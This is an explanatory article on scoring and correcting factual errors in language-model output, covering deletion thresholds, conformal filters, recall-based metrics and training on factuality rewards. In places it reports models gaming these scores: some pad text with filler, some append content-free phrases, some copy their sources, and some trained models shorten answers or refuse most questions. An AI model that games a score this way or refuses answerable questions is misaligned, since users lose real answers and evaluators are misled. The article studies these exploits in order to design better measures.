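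We can use the same rule to choose between editor D, who deletes the two unverifiable claims, and editor F, who keeps them. If each claim is 50% likely to be true, D's edit is right when h = 3 and F's is right when h = 0.25.

Kalai and colleagues propose building this rule into tests of short answers. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, with one point for a correct answer, zero for "I don't know" and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a mistake. With t = 0.75 the penalty is 3, as in the table. The instructions need to state t because a model has no other way to determine how cautious to be. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) similarly argues that most training methods that penalize errors build in one fixed attitude to risk.

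The rule requires reliable probabilities and assumes that claims can be valued separately. Both v and h vary from claim to claim, even within a text. For example, a wrong drug dose can do far more harm than a wrong date of birth.

### Replace, delete, generalize or flag?

Deletion is one of four possible responses to a doubtful claim. Suppose a biography says that a woman moved to Paris in 1931, and this is 60% likely to be true. The values below are invented, with v = 1 and h = 3 for an exact year stated without qualification.

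| Response | New wording | Chance of being true | Worth if true | Harm if false | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | "in 1931" | 0.60 | 1.0 | 3.0 | −0.60 |
| Replace, if a search finds a well-supported year | "in 1934" | 0.95 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 0.80 |
| Delete | (nothing) | – | – | – | 0.00 |
| Make less specific | "in the 1930s" | 0.90 | 0.6 | 3.0 | 0.24 |
| Mark as uncertain | "possibly in 1931" | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.10 |

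Replacement is best when good evidence exists. Without such evidence, "in the 1930s" does better than deletion here, but only because it is much more likely to be true than the exact year. If its probability of being true were 0.80 instead of 0.90, its expected value would be −0.12 and deletion would be better.

Marking the claim as uncertain keeps the detail, but how much this helps depends on how readers interpret the warning. Jiang and colleagues point out that people may not know how much confidence "likely" or "I guess" conveys. Even "an 80% chance" is ambiguous, since it might refer to the model's confidence or to how often such answers are right. If readers ignore "possibly", the flagged claim does as much harm as the original.

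Vaguer wording can also go wrong. Jiang and colleagues trained a model to rewrite claims to suit a requested level of confidence. Given a claim that Miguel Díaz was born on May 8, 1994, the model produced "in the year 1994" at a moderate level, which is sensible. At a higher level of confidence, it wrote that he was born on a day that is not a typical or common birthdate. A reader learns nothing from that sentence, so deleting it would have been better.

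### When leaving something out misleads

Gao and colleagues, who designed RARR, list among its limitations that it tends to keep claims it cannot attribute to a source. They write that some of these claims need no source but others are hallucinations that RARR should remove, and that deciding which claims need a source can be subjective. A reader who trusts the revised text may assume that someone has checked the claims that remain.

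Deletion can also introduce factual errors. *Evaluating Factuality in Text Simplification* (Devaraj, Sheffield and colleagues, 2022) counts three kinds of factual error in simplified text: inserted, substituted and lost information. Annotators compared each original sentence with its simpler version and rated the severity of each kind of error. A rating of 1 means a real change that preserves the main idea, and 2 means that the main idea is lost.

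Deletion was the most common problem, even in simplifications written by people. In test sentences from Newsela, a collection of news stories that professionals rewrote for easier reading, 40.8% had a deletion rated 1 and 42.9% had one rated 2. In Wikilarge, which pairs ordinary and simple Wikipedia sentences, the figures were 18.0% and 3.5%. Devaraj and colleagues use "error" broadly and accept that some of these deletions may be appropriate for a simplification system. The sentences in both datasets were also matched automatically, so some content that seems missing may appear in a neighboring sentence. For these reasons, the high Newsela figures do not mean that most of its stories mislead readers.

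Deleting a few words can make a sentence false. One original sentence from a copyright license allows people to add short passages to the list of cover texts "in the Modified Version" of a document. The simplified sentence drops those four words, implying that people may add the passages to the unmodified document too, which the license implicitly forbids. The annotators gave this deletion the highest severity rating, although its edit distance is tiny.

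A claim-based score could catch that error, because the license does not support the shortened sentence. It would miss an omission that leaves every remaining claim true. For example, a text might say that a treatment helped nine patients in ten and that the trial had only ten patients. Deleting the second claim leaves a supported statement that makes the evidence sound far stronger than it is.

The threshold rule can take this into account. If leaving out a true claim does harm m, deletion has an expected value of −p · m instead of zero, and the corrector should keep the claim when

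p > h / (v + h + m)

With v = 1, h = 3 and m = 4, the threshold falls from 0.75 to 0.375. A corrector should therefore be less ready to delete a doubtful warning or qualifier than doubtful trivia. Estimating m is difficult because a corrector that evaluates claims one at a time cannot detect when one claim changes the meaning of another.

### Conformal factuality

The threshold rule relies on the probability that a claim is true, and models' own estimates of this can be very inaccurate. Conformal factuality, the claim filter described earlier, sets its cutoff from labeled examples, so it doesn't rely on those estimates directly. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) introduced the method in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* and tested it on answers from GPT-4.

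1. GPT-4 answers a question and splits its answer into claims.
2. A scoring function rates each claim. The most successful one had GPT-4 write five more answers to the same question and checked how many of them supported the claim.
3. People label the claims in a set of n calibration answers as true or false. For each answer, the method finds the lowest cutoff that removes every false claim.
4. The method sorts the n cutoffs and picks the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where 1 − α is the target, such as 80%.
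5. For a new question, the system deletes every claim that scores below this cutoff and merges the rest into a text.

With nine calibration answers and a target of 80%, the method uses the eighth-lowest cutoff, because (9 + 1) × 0.8 = 8. The new answer has its own, unknown cutoff. If the new question comes from the same mix as the calibration questions, the new answer's cutoff is equally likely to fall in any of ten positions among the other nine. There is therefore an 80% chance that it is no higher than the eighth, in which case the filter removes every false claim.

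The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − α, the evidence supports every claim in the filtered answer. This is stricter than 80% factual precision, since one unsupported claim among twenty makes the whole answer a failure. But the probability is an average over questions and possible calibration sets, not a guarantee for each question or topic, so a filter could meet its target overall while failing often on medical questions. In tests that repeatedly split 50 labeled questions in half, the average result was very close to the target, but results from single splits had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points.

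An empty answer satisfies the guarantee because it contains no unsupported claims. The proof depends on this convention because it ensures that every calibration answer has at least one safe cutoff, one high enough to remove everything. With nine calibration answers and a target of 95%, the required cutoff's position is 9.5, rounded up to 10, but there are only nine cutoffs. The filter must then delete every claim to meet the guarantee. Mohri and Hashimoto acknowledge that a valid filter may return uninformative or empty answers.

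The guarantee also fails if new questions or answers differ from the calibration examples. When Chen and colleagues tested conformal filters on answers written with reference documents, they calibrated one on GPT-4's claims and applied it to answers from the small open model Qwen3-4B. The share of fully supported answers could fall below the target, most clearly on mathematics problems. Adding plausible false claims to the test answers had a similar effect. Adding them to the calibration answers as well brought the share back to the target, but left many more answers empty.

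### How much text does the filter remove?

Mohri and Hashimoto's results depended heavily on the task. The figures below are approximate and use the scoring function based on five extra answers.

| Task | Fully supported before | Fully supported after | Claims removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 25% | 80% | 50% |
| Search questions | 75% | 90% | 25% |
| Mathematics problems | 75% | 90% | 10% |

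Factuality scores rose the most on the biographies, which also lost the largest share of their claims. Most biographies lost about half, so the filter was shortening answers in general and not just emptying the hard ones. Whether the higher scores justify the deletions depends on how many of the deleted claims were true, which we can't tell from the share removed.

Published examples of filtered GPT-4 answers show some of what readers can lose through deletion. GPT-4's biography of the Indian high jumper Sharad Kumar said he had polio as a child and took up sport despite this. The filtered version says he did so "despite his condition" without naming it. Asked about John Estes, GPT-4 listed four people with that name and said it needed more information to choose between them. The filter kept only a blues musician, so the answer no longer warns that the name is ambiguous. But the filter correctly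 removed a wrong step from a mathematics answer, leaving a partial solution that a student could finish.

In *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (October 2026), Rehman and Yeh let a model decide when to search for more evidence, then filtered its answer. They report results for a range of targets, and the table shows those for GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, on HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts), Natural Questions and TriviaQA.

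| Target | Claims removed, HotpotQA | Claims removed, Natural Questions | Claims removed, TriviaQA | Empty answers, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 80% | 7% | 37% | 2% | 21% |
| 85% | 26% | 53% | 17% | 37% |
| 90% | 38% | 64% | 30% | 49% |
| 92.5% | 51% | 76% | 42% | 64% |
| 95% | 76% | 89% | 57% | 83% |

The last increase in the target removes an especially large share of claims. On HotpotQA, raising it from 92.5% to 95% removed half of the claims that were left. With 30 calibration answers, a 95% target selects the highest of the 30 cutoffs, so a single false claim with a very high score can determine how much the filter deletes from every other answer.

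On Natural Questions, 65% of the unfiltered answers were fully supported. After filtering at the 95% target, 17% of answers still had content and 89% of those were fully supported, so only about 15% of questions received a non-empty, fully supported answer. The share of answers with an unsupported claim fell from 35% to about 2%. If a fully supported answer is worth 1, an empty one is worth 0, and one with an unsupported claim does harm h, filtering is better overall only when h is above about 1.5.

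The strictest target is not necessarily the best, even when errors count heavily. At h = 3, the same calculation gives −0.39 per question without a filter, 0.20 at the 90% target and 0.10 at the 95% target. Even these figures overstate the value of the stricter filter, because an answer cut down to one claim gets as much credit as a complete one.

These numbers come from 60 questions per dataset, and GPT-6 Luna checked its own claims. The scoring function rated claims by how closely they resembled the retrieved passages, which is a weak guide to whether they are true. A function that separated true claims from false ones more reliably would meet the same target with less deletion. It need not be a large model. Chen and colleagues found that a small model trained to judge whether one text supports another did as well as much larger language models, with less than a hundredth of the computation.

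Chen and colleagues also propose a direct test of how often the filter removes information the reader needs. They take answers that originally contained enough correct information to answer the question and count how many still do after filtering. An answer can fail this test however well supported its remaining claims are.

### Reasoning chains and vaguer claims

Deleting claims one by one works better for a biography, where most facts stand alone, than for a proof. If a filter removes the second step of an argument and keeps the third, the third may be true but no longer follows from the remaining text. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) therefore requires the remaining claims to form a coherent argument, with each step resting on earlier ones. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) notes that this approach needs information about which steps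 depend on which, and that this may be unavailable in practice.

Other successors make doubtful claims vaguer instead of deleting them. Jiang and colleagues had a model answer each question 100 times and grouped the answers that meant the same. Their system started with the most common answer, added similar ones, and wrote a claim that covered them all. If the model usually dates Brexit to 2020 but sometimes to 2019, the claim includes both years. They used labeled questions to set how broad the claims must be to reach a target accuracy. Simply asking the model to be less specific worked badly because it tended to replace names with "someone" or "something" however confident it was.

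Goren and colleagues apply the idea to long answers. For each doubtful claim, the model writes a series of increasingly vague versions and rates its confidence in each. The system keeps the most specific version above a chosen confidence threshold and deletes the claim only if none qualifies. Compared with deletion at the same level of retained information, this lowered the error rate by about 13% on average on questions from 38 subject areas, a smaller gain than on biographies. The method's error rate was only about 7% to 8% lower on average than when the model could revise each doubtful claim however it liked.

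They also use labeled examples to set the threshold, but they target the share of claims that are false rather than the share of answers with no false claims. Over repeated tests, the average error rate came close to the target. An answer with nineteen true claims and one false one can be acceptable under this target, so there is less reason to delete every claim in it.

### Training a model to meet a requested level

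All these methods edit an answer after the model has written it. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Factuality on Demand*, instead trained a model to write at a level of factuality that the user requests. They used Mistral-7B, a small open model from 2023, and built the training examples by deletion:

1. Mistral writes a biography, and GPT-4 splits it into claims.
2. Mistral judges whether each claim is true, and the probability it gives to the word "True" serves as its confidence.
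3. The system deletes claims from the least confident upwards until the share supported by Wikipedia reaches the requested level.
4. GPT-4 joins the remaining claims into a text, keeping the original phrasing where it can.

The researchers repeated this for levels from 10% to 100% and trained Mistral on 3,302 of the resulting examples. They then tested it on 183 other people. The table shows how often an answer reached the requested share of supported claims.

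| Method | 80% requested | 90% requested | 100% requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 15.9% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Prompt that states the level | 14.8% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Trained model, same prompt | 18.7% | 12.6% | 23.6% |

At the strictest setting (the 100% level), 23.6% of the trained model's answers contained only verified facts, while neither baseline produced any such answer. Stating the level in the prompt did not help the untrained model. Training clearly taught the model to respond to the request, but most of its answers still failed at this level.

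Gong and colleagues also plot factuality against informativeness. At the same level of factuality, their trained model generally gives more information than two baselines, though they describe the gap as small. Both baselines are prompted models that write freely, though the paper sometimes describes one as filtering. The plot therefore does not show whether training works better than an actual filter, such as Mohri and Hashimoto's.

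The meaning of the curve also depends on how informativeness is measured, and the paper gives two definitions. The introduction defines it as the number of supported claims divided by the length of the answer, so one short true sentence can score as high as a full biography. The methods section instead counts all claims, correct or not, so invented facts raise the score. Counting only supported claims, without dividing by length, would avoid both problems.

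The results at 90% and 100% suggest that the trained model may have relied on very short answers. When 100% was requested, 23.6% of answers contained only supported claims. Those answers also pass the 90% test, and their share alone is almost twice the pass rate when 90% was requested. A sharp cut in length at the 100% setting would explain this, since a single safe claim is enough to pass. The curve averages over all answers, so it doesn't show how much the fully supported ones contained.

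The training examples include trivial deletions. Suppose a biography has five claims and only the second most confident one is false. To reach 100%, the system deletes claims starting with the least confident, so it removes three true claims before the false one and leaves only one. An editor who knew which claim was false would have kept four, and one who also had the right fact could have corrected the false claim and kept all five.

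## Can a score for coverage close the loophole?

A penalty for editing works only when there is an original text to compare with. If someone asks a model for a biography of Mary I of England, no earlier version exists, so the model can leave information out without deleting anything. Scoring the answer then requires comparing it with what a good answer would contain.

The biography of Mary that Min and colleagues published is accurate, but it ends with her half-brother Edward VI on the throne and never explains how she became queen.

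Measuring factual recall would expose this gap, but it requires a list of the facts that belong in the biography. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) notes that nobody can write a complete list for most long answers. Evaluators have therefore often used the amount of text or the number of supported claims instead.

### A penalty for short texts

The code that Min (2023) released for FActScore multiplies each response's precision by a penalty based on its number of claims, n:

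penalty = 1 if n > 10

penalty = exp(1 − 10/n) if n ≤ 10

The formula has the same form as the brevity penalty used to score machine translation. Users can change the threshold of ten or turn the penalty off. The table shows the penalized scores for the edited biographies, including F's. E's score is again the one a checker that ignores relevance would give.

| Editor | Claims | Precision | Penalty | Score |
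|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (changes nothing) | 10 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| B (deletes four claims) | 6 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| C (keeps one claim) | 1 | 1.00 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| D (repairs two, deletes two) | 8 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| E (changes the subject) | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| F (repairs two, deletes none) | 10 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

The penalty correctly puts C last, but it also ranks the uncorrected text above B's, and F slightly above D, because it counts false claims toward the length. With s of n claims supported, the score is (s/n) · exp(1 − 10/n), which rises with n until n reaches 10. Adding a false claim to a text with fewer than ten claims can therefore raise its score. Replacing the four claims B deleted with four invented ones would raise B's score from 0.51 to 0.60.

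This flaw rarely affects the comparisons the penalty was meant for. Min's documentation equates ten claims with about two sentences and says the penalty usually leaves the ranking of systems unchanged. The systems in the 2023 human study averaged 26 to 41 claims per biography. The penalty is much less suitable for judging corrections to a short text, where one deletion can change the score a lot.

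The penalty also doesn't apply to empty answers, which FActScore leaves out of its average, so C would score higher by deleting the last claim too. An optional setting detects refusals by looking for texts that begin with "I'm sorry" or contain "provide more". With that setting on, a model could get a weak biography excluded by including the words "provide more".

### Counting supported claims up to K

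A better substitute for recall counts only supported claims. Jerry Wei and colleagues introduced one in 2024 with SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator. SAFE splits a response into claims, rewrites each to make sense on its own, discards irrelevant claims, and checks the rest with Google Search. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* points out that this process is slow and expensive, since a long response can contain hundreds of claims and each needs several steps.

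The accompanying score, F1@K, sets a target of K supported claims. *VERISCORE* (2024), which adopts it, defines it as follows for a response with s supported claims out of n:

recall = min(s / K, 1)

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), or 0 if s = 0

An empty text scores 0, and so does E's text if the relevance check discards all ten of its claims. The table shows E's score without that check.

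| Editor | K = 1 | K = 6 | K = 10 | K = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (changes nothing) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| B (deletes four claims) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| C (keeps one claim) | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| D (repairs two, deletes two) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| E (no relevance check) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| F (repairs two, deletes none) | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.53 |

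At K = 10, the score ranks D first among the texts about the right person and C last. At K = 6, B ties with D, because six supported claims already meet the target and D's two repairs add nothing to its score. At K = 1, C ties with them too, and the deletion loophole is fully open again. B scores higher than F up to K = 7, and F scores higher from K = 8.

The algebra explains this pattern. As long as s is no greater than K, the formula simplifies to

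F1@K = 2s / (n + K)

Until a text reaches the target of K supported claims, adding a claim raises the expected score if the claim's chance of being supported is more than half the current score. After that, recall can't rise and only precision matters, so deleting any claim that is less likely than average to be supported raises the score. For the earlier text with five claims, whose chances of support run from 0.95 down to 0.40, the expected score is highest with all five claims if K = 5, but with only the two most likely claims if K = 2.

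Like other scores that give 0 to an empty text, F1@K can reward guessing. C's text scores 0.18 at K = 10, so adding any claim with more than a 9% chance of being supported would raise its expected score.

### Who chooses K?

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes K as the number of supported facts that a user wants, but evaluators often infer K from what models write. *VERISCORE* sets K for each subject area to the median number of claims across all the models' responses, so adding several long-winded models to a comparison can lower a concise model's score.

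A target based on models' output can be misleading. Min and colleagues found that human-written biographies were more accurate than those of any model they tested, but contained only 29 claims on average. GPT-4's averaged 61, of which about 73% were supported. If K were 61, GPT-4 would score roughly 0.73, while the human biographies would score only 0.64 even if every claim in them were supported. Their writers may have judged that 29 facts were enough.

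A single K also sets the same target number of facts for every question. Someone who asks when a bridge opened and who designed it needs two facts, but a complete answer would have a recall of 0.1 at K = 20. A history of the Ottoman Empire could reach full recall with 20 facts about one battle. The choice of K matters even more if a developer trains a model on the score, because K then influences how much the model writes.

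### Lists of reference facts

Recall is simple to measure when the task supplies the facts. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* gives the model a set of claims and asks for a text that includes all of them and nothing else. The evaluator only has to count how many of the claims appear. Santillana's Formula 1 test had the same advantage.

For open questions, someone has to build the list of facts that an answer should cover. In *VERIFACT*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built such lists for the 1,096 questions in a test called FactRBench. They took 649 from real conversations with chatbots and 447 from Reddit forums on science, history, engineering and economics. They excluded questions with too many acceptable answers to list, such as a request for the ten best restaurants in Tokyo.

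To collect reference facts for the chatbot questions, the researchers had four language models write answers and kept every claim that a web search supported. For the Reddit questions, they extracted facts from popular human answers, using only questions with at least two answers of 70 words or more. Recall is the share of these reference facts that a new answer contains.

Liu and colleagues also tried to make the claims more complete. SAFE's splitter had extracted the claim that the price of gold could drop by 20–50% or more, but left out that this would require demand for gold jewelry to disappear. Liu and colleagues' system, VeriFact, uses three language models to look for missing conditions and links between claims, then adds them. Completing claims also affects precision, because when people did it by hand, the checker's verdict changed for about a quarter of the claims and the number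 of supported claims fell sharply.

The results below come from models that are now old, but they show how much recall depends on who wrote the list.

| Model | Precision, all questions | Recall, chatbot questions | Recall, Reddit questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3 | 77.1 (helped write the list) | 16.5 |
| Mistral-123B | 82.2 | 67.3 | 16.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 82.8 | 62.8 | 16.9 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 76.5 | 68.4 (helped write the list) | 13.8 |
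| Llama 3.1-70B | 71.9 | 58.0 | 14.4 |

GPT-4o led Mistral-123B by about ten points on lists that included its own facts, but the two tied on the Reddit lists. Llama 3.1-405B had a similar lead over the smaller Llama model but fell slightly behind it on the Reddit lists. Liu and colleagues warn that scores may be inflated for models that contributed facts to the lists, and these comparisons suggest that the effect is large.

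Several people answering the same Reddit question bring up different examples and side issues, and the list includes them all, so the low scores don't mean that the models left out five sixths of what readers needed. But in one clear failure, Llama 3.1-70B was asked why English was not the official language of the United States and replied that the country had no federally mandated official language, without giving a reason. That answer scored 100 for precision and 33.7 for recall.

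### Weighting facts by importance

A plain list gives a queen's route to the throne the same weight as the name of her tutor. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, therefore weight each fact by its importance:

1. A search retrieves documents about the question.
2. A language model extracts facts from them, and the system merges duplicates.
3. Another prompt rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance (how directly it helps answer the question) and for salience (how central it is to the topic).
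4. The system rescales both ratings to run from 0 to 1 and adds them, with adjustable weights, to get the fact's importance.

Weighted recall is then

recall = total importance of the facts covered / total importance of all facts on the list

With the two scales weighted equally, a fact rated 5 on both has an importance of 2, and one rated 2 on both has 0.5, so omitting the first lowers recall four times as much. Weighting by importance would penalize the biography of Mary heavily, but it also reduces the reward for fixing small errors. Suppose a reference list for the running example contains the six supported facts, the two correct years, and two facts that no editor mentions. If every fact counts equally, D's recall is 0.80 and B's is 0.60. If the six facts have an importance of 1 each, the years 0.5 each, and the missing facts 2 each, D's recall is 0.64 and B's is 0.55, so D's lead shrinks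 from 0.20 to 0.09.

Jafari and colleagues tested six models on 183 biographies and on 200 questions from each of two other collections. They found that models cover the few most important facts more reliably than the full list of facts. They also conclude that models are generally better at precision than at recall. That holds for the biographies and for one of the other collections, but on the third, LongFact, three of the six models had higher recall than precision.

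The LongFact results also show that answers with more claims can have only slightly higher recall, and lower precision. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote about 60 claims per answer and GPT-4o-mini about 38, but Gemini's recall was less than two points higher (44.4 against 42.6) and its precision was ten points lower (28.6 against 38.6).

The absolute figures need more caution. On biographies, the best model had a recall of 10.9% and a precision of 14.1%, far below the precision found in earlier studies with the same prompts. The checker used only the retrieved documents and labeled most claims "not supported" rather than contradicted, so the evidence may have been too narrow. The extraction prompt also contains instructions to list unusual facts and avoid general statements. The resulting list may leave out ordinary facts that belong in any biography, and later weighting can't restore them.

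*Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) replaces numerical ratings with tiers. A language model checks each required point in an answer and gives 1 if the answer meets it, a fraction if the answer is right but imprecise (such as the correct genus but not the species), 0 if the point is missing, and a negative score if the answer contradicts it. Each tier has a fixed weight, so many minor points can't outweigh a few essential ones. An error lowers the score more than an omission does, so the rubric discourages guessing more than F1@K does. But it doesn't penalize false statements that no check covers, so it still needs a precision score beside it.

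### Padding with easy claims

A target for the number of claims encourages adding easy ones. A biography can say that its subject was a person, was born, had parents and lived somewhere. These filler claims are about the right person, so they may pass a lenient relevance check.

| Text | Precision | F1@10 |
|---|---|---|
| A's ten claims | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| A's ten claims and ten fillers | 0.80 | 0.89 |
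| C's one claim | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| C's one claim and nine fillers | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| D's eight claims | 1.00 | 0.89 |

Adding ten fillers to the uncorrected text ties it with D's careful revision, even though it still contains all four unsupported claims. Adding nine to C's text moves it from last place to a perfect score. Padding therefore undermines both precision and F1@K.

Models can easily learn to raise their scores with obvious or repeated facts. In *Core*, Zhengping Jiang and colleagues wrote a few sample biographies in two deliberately bad styles, one full of obvious statements and one that repeated easy facts in different words. They used the samples to generate training data for Mistral-7B and the much weaker GPT-2, released in 2019. On FActScore's biography task, GPT-2's uninformative texts scored 82.2%, while ordinary biographies from Mistral scored 54.0%.

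Padding can also hide errors. The researchers took Mistral's supported claims, made about half of them false, and appended sentences from the trained models. With enough padding, the corrupted biographies had higher FActScores than the clean ones.

### How Core selects claims

Core adds a step between splitting a text into claims and checking them. It gives each claim a weight and selects the set with the highest total weight, subject to two conditions:

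- No selected claim may follow from another selected claim.
- At least a chosen share of the selected claims must follow from the sentences they came from, because splitters make mistakes.

The weight measures how surprising a claim is to someone who knows only obvious things about the subject. For biographies, these include that the subject is a person, exists, breathes and is famous. For a claim c and a set H of such statements,

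weight(c) = the smallest value of −log P(c | h) for any h in H

Here P(c | h) is a model's estimate of the probability that c is true if h is true. A claim that is certain once we know the subject is a person has a weight of 0, and one with a probability of 1% has a weight of 4.6. In the experiments, Core also dropped claims that follow from the obvious statements, and could give irrelevant sentences a weight of 0.

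The first condition removes repetition. Core keeps only the most specific of the nested claims about Michael Collins, that he was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11 in 1969, because the others follow from it. The weights also penalize listing every possible answer. If a text says that a coin landed both heads and tails, Core selects the improbable combined claim, which is false, and the text scores 0 instead of 50%.

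The table shows the effect on the biographies, with all scores in percent.

| Text | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary | 54.0 | 49.6 |
| Mistral, uninformative | 83.0 | 36.2 |
| Mistral, repetitive | 78.0 | 21.9 |
| GPT-2, uninformative | 82.2 | 0.7 |
| GPT-2, repetitive | 35.4 | 5.4 |

Core ranks the ordinary biographies first again, and it did the same for ordinary texts in every other subject the researchers tested. The filter worked less well on geography, where Mistral's uninformative texts still scored 53.7%, compared with 78.3% for its ordinary ones. It also lowers the scores of honest writing. Scores for ordinary answers to medical questions fell from 83.4% to 71.3%, perhaps because good medical advice includes many statements that are true of almost any treatment.

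Core still measures precision, so deleting claims can still raise the score. C's single claim would score 100% if it were informative. Core and F1@10 work better together. If F1@10 counts only the claims that Core selects, and Core removes all the fillers, the scores for the padded versions of A and C return to 0.60 and 0.18.

### Phrases with no content

Some metrics reward padding that contains no facts. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested six metrics that score a whole summary against its source document. They found that word pairs such as "the document" and "document discusses" were common in high-scoring summaries. They then tried two phrases, the fragment "the document discusses" and a sentence saying that the summary entails information in the document.

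These phrases scored over 0.2 higher than the real summaries on four of the six metrics (SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck) when used in place of a summary. Appending them to real summaries raised scores by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting an error did. In one example, which the researchers say they picked for effect, AlignScore's rating of a sentence about the PlayStation 4's release date rose from 0.33 to 0.76.

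On most of the metrics, appending a random sentence from the source also raised the score of an inaccurate summary by at least as much as correcting the error did. A corrector that optimized one of these metrics could copy a sentence from the source and leave the mistake in place.

The sixth metric, which prompts GPT-4o-mini to rate the summary directly, gave nearly the same scores after the phrases were added, so it is the safest of the six against this trick. But it sometimes relied on the model's training data instead of the source. When the source had been altered to contradict well-known facts, the model rated an unsupported but true summary above a supported one in 3.1% of cases, compared with 0.2% for unaltered sources. The error is rare, but it matters for correction because the evidence may be newer than the training data.

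### What can a model still exploit?

Combining F1@K with a relevance check and Core blocks most of the tricks in the running example. C has too few claims, E's claims are irrelevant, and fillers no longer count. The easiest remaining exploit is to write about minor details, because Core rewards surprising facts, many of which are unimportant. A biography of Mary could list her jewels, her godparents and the dates of her journeys. Each fact would be relevant, unique and hard to guess, and together they could reach any K without explaining how she became queen.

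Importance-weighted recall against a reference list deals with this directly, and it is the strongest of these measures if the evaluated models had no part in writing the list. But the deletion loophole remains for claims that aren't on the list, because removing a doubtful one can raise precision without changing recall. Warnings and qualifications are at particular risk of being deleted. In the earlier example of a medical trial, leaving out that there were only ten patients doesn't lower a model's score if this fact isn't on the list.

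A list of reference facts also sets no upper limit on length. Min and colleagues observe that PerplexityAI could have gotten a perfect FActScore by copying the right Wikipedia page. If the reference facts came from that page, the copy would have perfect recall too. Someone who asked for a short biography would get the whole article. Only a length limit or a penalty for each unnecessary claim would lower the copy's score.

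## What do models learn when they are trained on factuality scores?

Developers also train models on factuality scores by rewarding responses that score well. A flaw in the score can then change what a model writes, as well as how it ranks. Models trained this way have learned to write less, copy their sources, decline questions, and add true but off-topic statements.

### From a score to a reward

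Many recent studies use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. Each step of training works as follows:

1. The model writes several responses to the same prompt.
2. A program scores each response, for example by its factual precision.
3. The program subtracts the group's average from each score and usually divides by the standard deviation. The result is the response's advantage.
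4. The training algorithm makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Many versions add a KL penalty, which grows as the model's word probabilities move away from those of the original model. It resembles a penalty on edits, but it applies to changes in the model's probabilities instead of changes to a text.

Suppose a model writes four biographies of the same person and the reward is precision alone.

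| Supported claims / all claims | Precision | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 20/40 | 0.50 | −1.07 |
| 18/30 | 0.60 | −0.53 |
| 14/20 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| 1/1 | 1.00 | 1.60 |

Only the one-claim biography becomes more likely. The biography with the most supported facts has the lowest advantage, so training discourages it most.

A one-off evaluation scores responses the model would have written anyway, so a loophole matters only if the model happens to use it. Training samples thousands of responses and reinforces those that score above average. If one response in a hundred exploits a flaw in the score, training makes that kind of response slightly more common, so it appears in more samples and is reinforced again. Researchers call this reward hacking. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimize for it.

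Other methods collect the training data in advance. Direct preference optimization (DPO), for example, uses pairs of responses to train a model to prefer the higher-scoring one. The choice of pairs can create the same incentive. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues observed that the more factual response tends to be shorter because it leaves out false statements, so they used only pairs in which the responses differed in length by no more than about 10%.

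### Shorter answers and copied sentences

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, trained models to answer questions from retrieved passages. The reward was the share of sentences that the passages supported, which is factual precision measured over sentences instead of claims. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model. "Empty" sentences are those that a checker accepts given only the question, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. The last column shows how often the expected short answers appear in the text. All figures except the word counts are percentages.

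| Training | Supported sentences | Words per answer | Text copied | Empty sentences | Refusals | Expected answers present |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 74 | 38.8 | 21.5 | 6.1 | 45.5 |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 14 | 72.8 | 18.1 | 0.0 | 27.6 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 92.3 | 60 | 39.2 | 28.5 | 14.7 | 41.8 |
| GRPO with a penalty for copying | 92.0 | 37 | 11.8 | 67.4 | 64.5 | 20.2 |
| DPO | 94.6 | 56 | 53.4 | 16.9 | 1.7 | 41.8 |

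Training with GRPO alone produced an almost perfect score but much worse answers. The answers shrank to less than a fifth of their original length, and most of the remaining text was copied word for word from the passages. Copying raises the reward because a copied sentence nearly always has support. Before training, the model's own sentences were unsupported 3.7 times as often as the sentences it copied.

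With the KL penalty, the model copied as often as it had before training, but it refused more than twice as often. With the penalty for copying, the model stopped copying but declined almost two thirds of the questions. Both versions still scored higher than the untrained model.

GRPO also gives every sentence the advantage of the whole answer, so it makes copied sentences more likely when they appear in high-scoring answers and sound original sentences less likely when they appear in low-scoring ones. In answers from untrained models, it would have raised the probability of 72.0% of the copied sentences and 75.5% of the supported sentences that the models wrote themselves, counting only sentences whose probability it would have changed.

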